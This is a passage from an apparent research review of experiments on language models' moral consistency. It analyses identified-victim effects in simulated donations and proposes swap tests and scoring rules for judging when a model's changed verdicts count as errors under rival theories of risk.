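Five of the 16 models gave the named child the full $5 every time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct, also gave $5 to the famine victims, so the $5 limit would have hidden any preference. Leaving out these two raises the pooled effect to 0.265.

A ceiling can also inflate d by reducing the standard deviation, since answers stuck at the maximum don't vary. This affects one of Raiyan's main conclusions, that training a model to follow instructions and please human raters strengthens the effect. His clearest evidence is that d was 0.47 in the original version of Llama 3 70B and 1.38 in the version with this training. But the gap in dollars grew only from 86 cents to 99 cents, so most of the increase in d comes from more uniform answers. The trained version might have given the child more than $5 if it could, so we can't tell from this experiment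 how much training changed the preference.

### What else changes with the name

Raiyan took both texts from Small and colleagues, so the new comparison has the same flaw as theirs. Only the story about Rokia describes what a donation will do.

The mismatch was worse in the tenth experiment. The prompt invited donations toward "the medical treatment described below", and the story described a sick child in a hospital or clinic. The alternative text gave numbers of poor and sick children in the region but described no treatment. The gap in donations grew to more than a dollar, with a d of about 1.1, five times the headline effect. Differences between the texts could account for much of that increase.

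Another problem is that the instructions in nine of the ten experiments described the model as a participant in a behavioral economics study who should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may be predicting what people do in such studies. The letter about Rokia is famous, so the training text may well include the published results. The model could then reproduce the identified victim effect even though the human experiments have mostly failed to replicate.

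Raiyan treats the effect as irrational from the start and calls the models that gave more to the famine victims "rationally inverted". An invariance test would penalize a gap in either direction. If the two appeals deserve equal sums, GPT-5.2 was as wrong to give the famine victims 68 cents more as it would have been to give Rokia 68 cents more. If the appeals deserve different sums, judging the models requires deciding which deserves more, and neither text gives enough information to do that.

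### Reasoning step by step

The sixth experiment added instructions to reason before answering. They changed the gap considerably.

| Instruction | Named child | Famine victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the donation's impact and effective use | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think step by step about the victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
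| Think step by step about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The second row surprised Raiyan, who had expected deliberation to reduce giving to the named child, as arithmetic did in the human experiments. Instead, gifts to the child rose by 26 cents, while gifts to the famine victims rose by one cent. He suggests that a model writing out its reasoning produces sympathetic sentences that reinforce one another, but says that someone still needs to check this against the reasoning itself. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction mentions the donation's impact, and only the child's story describes what that impact will be.

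Models also reacted in opposite directions, which the pooled result hides. With the second instruction, d was 6.37 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, whose gifts to the child hardly varied from $5, and −1.10 for GPT-OSS-20B. The first row also includes models that reason, because DeepSeek R1 and the GPT-OSS models are designed to reason before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks them to.

The utilitarian instruction in the last row removed the gap mainly by raising gifts to the famine victims by 40 cents. Raiyan regards this as the most reliable correction and recommends putting similar instructions into systems that allocate aid. But the instruction tells the model to "maximize total welfare", which takes one side in the dispute about identified people. Someone could instead tell a model to follow Frick's theory and act on the strongest individual claim. Obeying either instruction would show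 that a model can apply a given theory, but not that the theory is right.

Neither appeal gives the cost of saving a life, so a model that reasoned about lives saved per dollar had to estimate that cost itself or reason without it.

### Teaching models about the effect

Small and colleagues had taught people about the effect, and Raiyan gave the models almost the same lesson. Raiyan says the result closely replicates the human one, but the only similarity is that total giving fell. People gave less to Rokia after the lesson, whereas the models gave named children as much as before and the famine victims 18 cents less, which widened the gap from 36 cents to 54.

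Raiyan calls this a bias blind spot, because about 94.5% of the models' answers showed awareness of the effect. But the models were asked whether they were aware of the effect by name, which makes "yes" an easy answer. The lesson was also ambiguous for a model playing a human participant. It included the statement that statistics seldom arouse strong reactions, but not that they should. A model imitating a person could take that as a reason to give less to the famine victims.

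In one version of a further experiment, the prompt described the preference for identified victims as irrational and told the model to be consistent and give where the money would do most good. The effect was 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 after two neutral descriptions of the research. But each conversation contained only one appeal, so the model could not match its gift to one it would have made in another conversation unless it had some fixed rule for both.

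In a separate experiment, models that saw both appeals together divided the $5 between them. On average they gave Rokia $2.47 and the general fund $1.28, and kept about $1.31. Raiyan says joint presentation weakens the effect, because the average donation in that condition lay between the averages for the two appeals shown alone. But the division of the money suggests that it strengthens the effect, since Rokia received $1.19 more than the fund when the appeals appeared together, compared with 16 cents more when they appeared separately. Inconsistency between separate conversations can't explain the $1.19 gap, because the models saw both appeals at once. There might have been a reason to favor Rokia, since only her part of the money had a named recipient whose life it was supposed to change.

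### One child, eight children and a growing description

The eighth experiment repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight. It is better controlled than the comparison between Rokia and the famine because the place and the type of illness stay the same.

| Description | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full story of each child | $3.59 | $3.59 |

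Full descriptions raised donations in both columns, and slightly more for the group, which is the opposite of the singularity effect. But the descriptions do more than identify the children. They include details about brothers, mothers and a body weight far below normal, from which the reader learns how ill the children are and who would grieve for them.

Raiyan takes the equal sums for one and eight children as proof that models ignore numbers once they have a full story. In the prompt, the children need "adequate funding", but no amount is given. If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, $5 buys about the same amount of treatment in either case, and equal gifts make sense. Equal gifts would be hard to defend if saving all eight cost the same total as saving one, as in Kogut and Ritov's appeal.

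The models also rated their own distress and sympathy, and a statistical analysis attributed a third of the descriptions' effect to these ratings, mostly to distress. But the prompt required the models to state the donation before the ratings, so the ratings could be explanations made up to fit a choice the models had already stated.

The ninth experiment built up the description of one child in steps. Adding an age of seven to a bare mention raised donations by 38 cents, the largest increase at any step. Donations then fell to a minimum of $3.27 as the description added that the child was a girl, that her name was Rokia and that she came from Bamako. Only a full story brought them back up, to $3.62. Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue", which describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. This is his most informative result about names, because the number of children stays at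 one throughout, and it provides no evidence that a name alone makes a model more generous. The experiment doesn't compare an identified person with a statistical one, because even the unnamed child in the first step is one particular child in need.

### Studies that measure verdicts

A donor can divide money between two people, but an official who must choose between a drug for Maria and an operation for Peter has to pick one. A model that gives $4 in one case and $3 in the other hasn't changed a verdict, so Raiyan's results can't be converted into a flip rate.

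Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come closer. They gave 22 models dilemmas with two options, one of which breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. In 138 cases they added a vivid description of the suffering that breaking the rule would end, such as terrified screams, and kept the options, the number of people and the main outcomes the same. They asked about each case 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options, and used little-known dilemmas to make memorized answers less likely.

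Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule. Most shifts, including those from two other types of added context, were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, vivid suffering raised willingness by 10.5 points. Sauter and Schirmer turned off the models' built-in reasoning for the main tests, and turning it on changed the results only marginally. By contrast, the changes were large in Raiyan's sixth experiment, where the instructions also specified what the models should think about.

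These additions describe suffering without naming anyone, and screams may indicate how badly off the hostages are. Sauter and Schirmer leave open whether models should respond to such details. They also show that a developer could reduce the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the emotional versions, and subtracting it could reduce or even reverse the shift.

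In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested emotional words separately from information about victims. They attached emotions to the narrator, who might, for example, buy a puppy from a breeder while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Positive emotions usually raised the models' ratings of how acceptable the act was, and negative ones lowered them. The shift exceeded a point in each direction on a seven-point scale for Qwen-3-8B but was small for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the most affected model, the emotions reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. People rating the same kinds of case showed no systematic shift. A tester who adds a moving story about a named victim could therefore be measuring a small model's response to emotional words, regardless of whose emotions they describe.

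All the models in these three studies date from early 2026 or before. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, October 2026) tested six later models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, but on a different ability. They had to find passages in 50 news articles that might trigger one of nine biases in readers, including the identified victim effect. Trained annotators had found passages that might trigger this effect in seven of the articles. Even with ten worked examples, the models averaged only 0.09 at locating these passages, where 1 is a perfect match. Seven articles are too few for a precise estimate, and the models received one-line definitions while the annotators had a full codebook. A model could also miss such passages in the news and still treat Maria and Patient 4417 the same.

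Raiyan's results are of little use for predicting how these later models would respond. The average of his 16 effects, counting each model once, is 0.37, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.79.

### The swaps still to be tested

| Swap | Closest result | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Name-only swap | Adding a gender, name and home to "a 7-year-old child" lowered donations | Whether replacing a name with a file number changes a verdict |
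| Group swap | One or eight fully described children received the same sum | Whether models favor the group when the same money saves everyone in it |
| Selection swap | None | Whether it matters that someone has already drawn the recipient |
| Risk-spread swap | None | Whether many small risks count for as much as one certain death |
| Treatment-prevention swap | None | Whether illness, timing or certainty changes the verdict |

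The comparison between Rokia and the famine isn't clearly a risk-spread swap, even though it sets one child against millions of unnamed people. Rokia is described only as facing a threat of hunger or even starvation, while the famine text includes 11 million Ethiopians who need food immediately. Neither text gives anyone's chance of dying, and many of the Ethiopians may be in as much danger as she is. Frick and Stefánsson would need those chances to say who has the stronger claim.

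The selection swap would be the easiest of the missing tests to add, because a tester would only have to change whether the recipient has already been chosen, as Small and Loewenstein did in their charity letters.

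## Which changed verdicts are errors, and how to score them

A tester who ran all five swaps on a current model would have to decide which of the changed verdicts to count as errors. That decision hardly depends on moral theory for two of the swaps, but for the other three, one theory forbids a change that another requires.

### The official's choice in numbers

On Rüger's scale, where life in full health is worth 10, Maria would lose 10 by dying and Peter would lose 2 by losing the use of his leg. On every view, the official should treat Maria. Now suppose the money would instead protect a hundred people, exactly one of whom will otherwise die. Which one dies is random and not yet determined, so each faces a 1 in 100 risk.

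Frick compares people one at a time, by their prospects. Each of the hundred has a claim of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 against Peter's claim of 2, so an official who treated Maria should now save Peter's leg. Ex post contractualists protect the hundred because somebody will lose 10. They could still protect them if the risks were independent, because Otsuka's discount would leave a claim of 6.3 against Peter's 2. A follower of Harsanyi also protects the hundred, since the expected loss is 10 in both cases. Francis does too, by adding up the hundred claims of 0.1.

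Stefánsson's theory gives a figure in between. If the moral value of a chance of survival is its square root, raising a hundred people's chances from 0.99 to 1 is worth

10 × 100 × (√1 − √0.99) ≈ 5.0

Saving Maria is worth 10. With a leg at stake, the official should therefore protect both Maria and the hundred. The verdict would change only if Peter stood to lose something worth between 5 and 10, such as the use of all four limbs, if that counts as a loss of 7. This range isn't firm, because Stefánsson treats the value of chances as one reason that other moral considerations can outweigh.

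A strict invariance test would mark Frick's pair of verdicts as an error. But an official who reaches them has understood both cases, done the arithmetic correctly and applied the theory as Frick states it. Calling the verdicts a mistake means rejecting the theory, and the number of changed verdicts is no reason to reject it.

### What each view predicts

The table gives the verdicts for all five swaps when the alternative is Peter's leg. "Life" means the life-saving option. In the bottom two rows, the expected number of deaths is one among a hundred people.

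| Swap | Ex post contractualism, or expected lives | Frick | Steuwer | Stefánsson, with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-only | Life both times | Life both times | Life both times | Life both times |
| Group | Life both times | Life both times | Life both times | Life both times |
| Selection | Life both times | Leg both times | Leg before the draw, life after it | Life both times |
| Risk-spread | Life both times | Life for Maria, leg when the risk is spread | As Frick, unless the victim's fate is already fixed | Life both times |
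| Treatment-prevention | Life both times | Life for Maria, leg when preventing future cases | As Frick, unless it is already settled who will fall ill | Life both times |

None of these views supports changing a verdict when only the name changes. Slote's appeal to empathy might permit it, but that appeal is hard to reconcile with the equal worth of lives.

In the group swap, a change from paying to refusing is almost as clearly an error. Maria is one of the five, so anyone who would pay to treat her alone has at least as much reason to pay when the same sum also treats four others. The opposite change can be correct, though. If the alternative were to save two strangers, someone who counts lives would choose the strangers over Maria alone, but would choose Maria's group of five over the strangers. The tester should therefore record the direction of each change.

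In the selection swap, a flip is defensible only on Steuwer's theory, and only if the draw is truly random. If the hospital picks the recipient by birthday and the official cannot learn the name, no view in the table predicts a flip, so testers can use that version when they want a selection item with a clear answer.

Zameska gives priority to people known to exist, which complicates the column for ex post contractualism. A prevention program may protect children who have not been born and may never be. On Zameska's view, they could count for less than Maria, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The tester can avoid the problem by stating that everyone at risk is already alive.

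### Five scoring rules

Each of the following rules turns a set of verdicts into a result, and each has its own blind spot.

| Rule | What it wrongly penalizes | What it wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Count every flip | A correct application of Frick's or Steuwer's theory | The same bad verdict in both versions |
| Count only flips that no view defends | Little, if the list of views is complete | A flip that matches some theory by accident |
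| Report flips by swap, without calling them errors | Nothing | Everything, until a reader decides |
| Check the verdict against a principle the model states first | Good judgment with a poor description of its reasons | A bad or vague principle |
| Apply the rule of the institution using the model | A justified departure from a bad rule | An unfair rule, faithfully applied |

Counting every flip as an error works when a hiring test changes only the applicant's name, because few people would defend a different decision. Basu and Chakraborty also tried to sort flips by the reasons the models gave. They took 140 flips and used a smaller language model to check whether the reasons for each decision implied the reasons for the other. They classed a flip as spurious if the reasons did, and as reasoned if they didn't, which was the case for 80% of the flips. If only spurious flips count as errors,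 a model that gave the size of each person's risk as its reason for saving Peter's leg would correctly avoid a penalty, but so would a model that favored Maria because of her photograph and then made up a reason about urgency.

Counting only undefended flips as errors avoids penalizing a model for following a minority theory, but the tester must decide which theories to include. Suikkanen's theory, for example, can defend a wide range of verdicts by itself because its weight for risk is adjustable. Scoring a model's verdicts as a set makes the rule stricter. Suppose a model saves the leg before the hospital's draw and funds the drug afterwards, but protects the hundred when chance will choose the victim. Steuwer's theory supports the change after the draw, and ex post contractualism supports protecting the hundred, but no column of the table contains both.

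van Nuenen and Sachdeva come close to reporting flips without a verdict on them. They separate rewrites that should leave a quarrel unchanged from added lines such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", to which a model might reasonably respond. They also report direction. When a narrator added that they had done nothing wrong, models blamed that narrator slightly more often, by 1.9 percentage points. A total flip rate would have hidden this. The disadvantage is that a company choosing between two models still has to decide which flips matter.

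Asking a model for its principle first seems the fairest approach because it holds the model to its own standard, but the request can change the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models, all from 2025 or earlier, to explain themselves before judging instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts on identical texts changed. A model can also state a principle too vague to violate, such as "weigh everyone's interests fairly". The tester can reduce both problems by asking, in a separate conversation, what percentage risk of death each person must face before protecting a group takes priority over saving one leg. Someone who follows Frick and uses Rüger's scale should answer 20%, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. The tester can then check whether the model's verdicts switch at the percentage it gave.

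An institution can remove much of the uncertainty by supplying its own rule. Basu and Chakraborty tested a suitable method, in which the language model only fills in a form with the facts of the case and a short program with fixed rules makes the decision. Flip rates fell for seven of nine models, and Kimi K2.5's rate dropped from 5.5% to zero. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model filled in the form inconsistently.

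The official's form might record each person's possible loss and risk, and the number of people. One program could multiply all three figures, which gives 10 for the hundred. Another could multiply only the loss and the risk, which gives 0.1. Although neither program would take a name or a photograph into account, because the form has no space for them, the institution still has to choose between the two results. Its stated rule may not match its practice, as Charlton found with NICE and the rule of rescue.

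For a general-purpose model not tied to an institution, the most defensible approach is to count changed verdicts that no moral theory defends as errors and report the others separately for each swap. This keeps disagreements between theories out of the error rate while still showing how the model behaves.

### Two models with the same flip rate

Two hypothetical models are each tested on 20 pairs per swap. Whenever Model B's verdict doesn't flip within a pair, it chooses the life-saving option both times.

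| Swap | Flips by Model A | Flips by Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Name-only | 0 | 16 |
| Group | 0 | 14 |
| Selection | 0 | 10 |
| Risk-spread | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment-prevention | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Model A gives exactly the verdicts in Frick's column. Model B funds Maria's treatment but usually saves the leg when she is called Patient 4417, and it often doesn't fund her treatment when four other patients join her. In half of the selection pairs, it saves the leg before the draw and funds the drug afterwards. If noise alone changes about 5% of verdicts, even four flips in 20 pairs would be unusual, so noise can't explain Model B's results.

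Both models have a flip rate of 40%. If the tester counts only flips that can't be justified on any view, Model A has none and Model B has 30, because Steuwer's theory justifies its ten selection flips. Scoring the verdicts as a set removes that justification, because Model B also protects the hundred when the victim will be determined by chance.

Judging each verdict by an institution's rule can reverse the models' ranking. There are 200 verdicts, two for each pair. Under a rule of maximizing expected lives, Model A is wrong 80 times and Model B 40 times. Model A's errors include 40 selection verdicts in which it saved the leg both before and after the draw and so never flipped. Under Frick's rule, Model A makes no mistakes and Model B makes 100. A hospital and a charity with different rules could therefore sensibly choose different models from the same results.

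### Separating a principle from a bias

A flip in a single risk-spread pair has several possible explanations. The model may have responded to the size of each person's risk or to the absence of Maria's name, or it may have been close to undecided. The tester can separate these by changing one thing at a time.

The most useful check is to keep the story fixed and vary only how many people share the risk. In every version, the official can either prevent one expected death or save Peter's leg.

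| People sharing one death | Risk for each | Strongest claim, for Frick | Value of protecting them, with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 17% | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 5.0 |

A model that follows Frick and values the leg at 2 should switch its verdict once, between four people and six, while one that follows Stefánsson should never switch when a leg is at stake. If the verdict changes as soon as a second person shares the danger, the model may be responding to certainty itself, or to whether there is a single identifiable victim. If the verdict goes back and forth as the group grows, none of these theories explains it.

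The tester can then repeat the series with a name and photograph for everyone. This should make no difference on any view in the table. If the model protects six named people but not six unnamed ones, the names and photographs have changed its verdict, and the shift in the switching point measures the size of the effect.

Lowering Peter's risk offers another check. Suppose he is still named but has only a 3% risk of losing his leg. His claim falls to 0.06, below the 0.1 that each of the hundred has, so a follower of Frick should go back to protecting them. A model that favored Peter because he was the only named person in the story would still choose him.

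Changing the size of Peter's loss distinguishes Frick's theory from Stefánsson's. If the loss is a leg, only Frick's theory changes its verdict when a hundred people share the danger. If the loss is 7, both theories change their verdicts, but ex post contractualism still does not. The tester should first ask the model to rank the losses as certain outcomes, since it may rank the loss of a leg differently from Rüger.

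Indecision calls for repeated runs. van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about the same quarrel fifteen times and measured how widely the verdicts spread:

NE = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

K is the number of possible verdicts, and p_k is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all possible verdicts are equally common. With two possible verdicts, a split of twelve to three gives about 0.72. When the result was about 0.05, the predicted chance that an edit would flip the verdict was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4, it was 35% to 55%.

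Edits also changed the verdict more often when the original verdict was that nobody was at fault (54.0% of the time) than when it was that the other person was at fault (8.9%). A high flip rate on risk-spread pairs might therefore mean only that the cases are hard. A model with a settled principle would answer consistently across repeated runs with two people, and across repeated runs with a hundred, but its answers might vary near five.

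Letting a model think for longer doesn't reliably settle such cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason before answering, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts still flipped. Three of these models showed their reasoning, so the researchers could look for signs that a model had rechecked its conclusion. When a model rechecked under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, because different models tended to recheck the same quarrels, presumably the difficult ones.

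The tester must also keep the instructions and their placement identical. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for open-ended advice changed 55%, and about a fifth of the replies to unedited quarrels then gave no verdict. Forcing a choice between Maria and Peter may therefore produce verdicts that the model wouldn't give someone who asked for advice.

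### High consistency without good judgment

Even a perfect score on these tests would be weak evidence of good judgment. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) shows how weak that evidence is, using models that have nothing to do with ethics. Most are small models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers to questions such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. The benchmark checks whether a model's answers to related questions obey 50 laws, without using the correct answers. For example, rewording a question should leave the probabilities almost unchanged, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

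The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. Feng also scored a dummy model that ignores the text and gives every possible answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than any real model, although its accuracy was 39.8%, no better than guessing.

The laws fall into five groups, and the dummy passes every test in four of them because equal probabilities stay equal when someone rewords a question, reorders the options or asks other questions alongside it. The laws in the fifth group require probabilities to change by the right amount. If a tester merges two of four equally likely options, for example, the merged option should receive 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, but the dummy gives each of the three remaining options 1/3. It passes eight of the 17 laws in that group, or 47.1%, so its total is (4 × 100 + 47.1) / 5 = 89.4.

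Coherence has some value, since the real models with more coherent answers also tended to give more accurate probabilities. But if a test includes only changes that shouldn't matter, a system can score well by ignoring the case.

The official's case therefore needs pairs in which every view requires the verdict to change between the two versions. For example, Maria will die without treatment in one version and recover without it in the other. A model that funds her treatment in both has failed, even though its verdict stayed the same. The official should likewise save the leg if Maria would lose only a fingertip to her illness. The tester should report missed changes alongside unwarranted ones, so that a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

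One of Feng's laws also suggests a test that is neutral between the theories. The tester asks whether the official should fund Maria's treatment and, in a separate conversation, whether it is false that the official should fund it. Answering yes to both is a contradiction, whatever one thinks about risk. In Feng's tests, when a standard phrase such as "Is it false that" negated a question, the probabilities for the question and its negation added up to one, within the permitted margin, only 7% of the time on average. In 87% of the failures, the model leaned toward yes on both questions or no on both.

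Kilov and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, since a model that listed the same generic considerations for every case would appear perfectly stable. They converted each list of moral considerations into a string of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were before and after they added irrelevant material. The average similarity for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. In several conditions, a much smaller model scored no higher than unrelated cases did, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

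Their result concerns the considerations models list, not the verdicts they reach. The irrelevant material often changed how many considerations a model listed, and Kilov and colleagues can't rule out moral differences too subtle for their measure to detect. Two lists could both mention death and the loss of a leg and still lead to opposite verdicts. Using the method alongside the swaps could help locate the cause of a flip. If a model lists the same considerations for Maria and Patient 4417 but reaches different verdicts, the change probably comes from how it weighs them. In a risk-spread pair, the tester would need to check whether the lists include the size of each person's risk, which an overall similarity score could easily miss.

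### Training for decisive arguments

Training can also raise consistency without improving judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding good moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical theory, then compared them in pairs and earned a reward for the ones it judged better.

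Training changed the model's results on several tests that it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the framing of a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
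| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, order flips fell by more than half, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted the framing of questions more often and did slightly worse at fable comprehension. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes its premises from the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach a verdict. They have not tested this explanation directly. Giving the untrained model four chosen examples reduced order flips more than training did, to 2.1%, but raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

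The study used one small model, and the training didn't penalize changed verdicts directly, so the results don't predict how such a penalty would affect a larger model. They do show that a model's answers can become steadier while it grows more willing to accept whatever the user assumes. In the official's case, such a model could give the same verdict whichever option comes first and still agree with any user who calls Maria's case the obvious priority.

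### What penalizing contested flips would teach

Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever its verdict changes in a risk-spread pair. The model can avoid the penalty by protecting both Maria and the hundred, or by saving Peter's leg in both cases. The second option lets Maria die to save a leg, which is wrong on every view in the table. To prevent this, the developer could also reward treating Maria. The model could then earn the full reward only by protecting the hundred as well, so the developer would have trained it to reject Frick's theory without giving a reason against it.

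The model might also learn the broader and worse lesson that the size of a person's risk is irrelevant. Suppose a doctor has one dose and two patients, one with a 90% risk of death and the other with a 2% risk. If the dose would remove either patient's risk, every view considered here favors treating the first. A model that had learned to ignore the size of a risk could get this wrong.

It is uncertain whether the lesson would spread that far. Paleka and colleagues found that correcting their forecaster's inconsistencies on chosen checks did not make it more consistent on others. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model that flipped less often on moral questions, but when it judged pairs of arguments written by people, reversing the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. A developer would have to test for both good and bad effects of a penalty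 on one swap elsewhere in the model's behavior.

A narrower approach avoids choosing a theory. The developer can penalize flips in name-only swaps and any loss of help when a group replaces one of its members, and include pairs that require a change so that a constant answer fails. For the contested swaps, the prompt can specify the principle. The model should save the leg when a hundred people share the danger if the prompt tells it to compare each person's prospects, but protect the hundred people if the prompt tells it to compare how people will actually fare. Each prompt then has a clear correct answer, and a model that changes its verdict between the two is following instructions.

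When no one has specified a principle, the developer can reward an answer that gives both verdicts and the assumption behind each. An official who receives such an answer still has to decide, but will know that the choice depends on how to weigh a small risk to many people against a certain loss to one.
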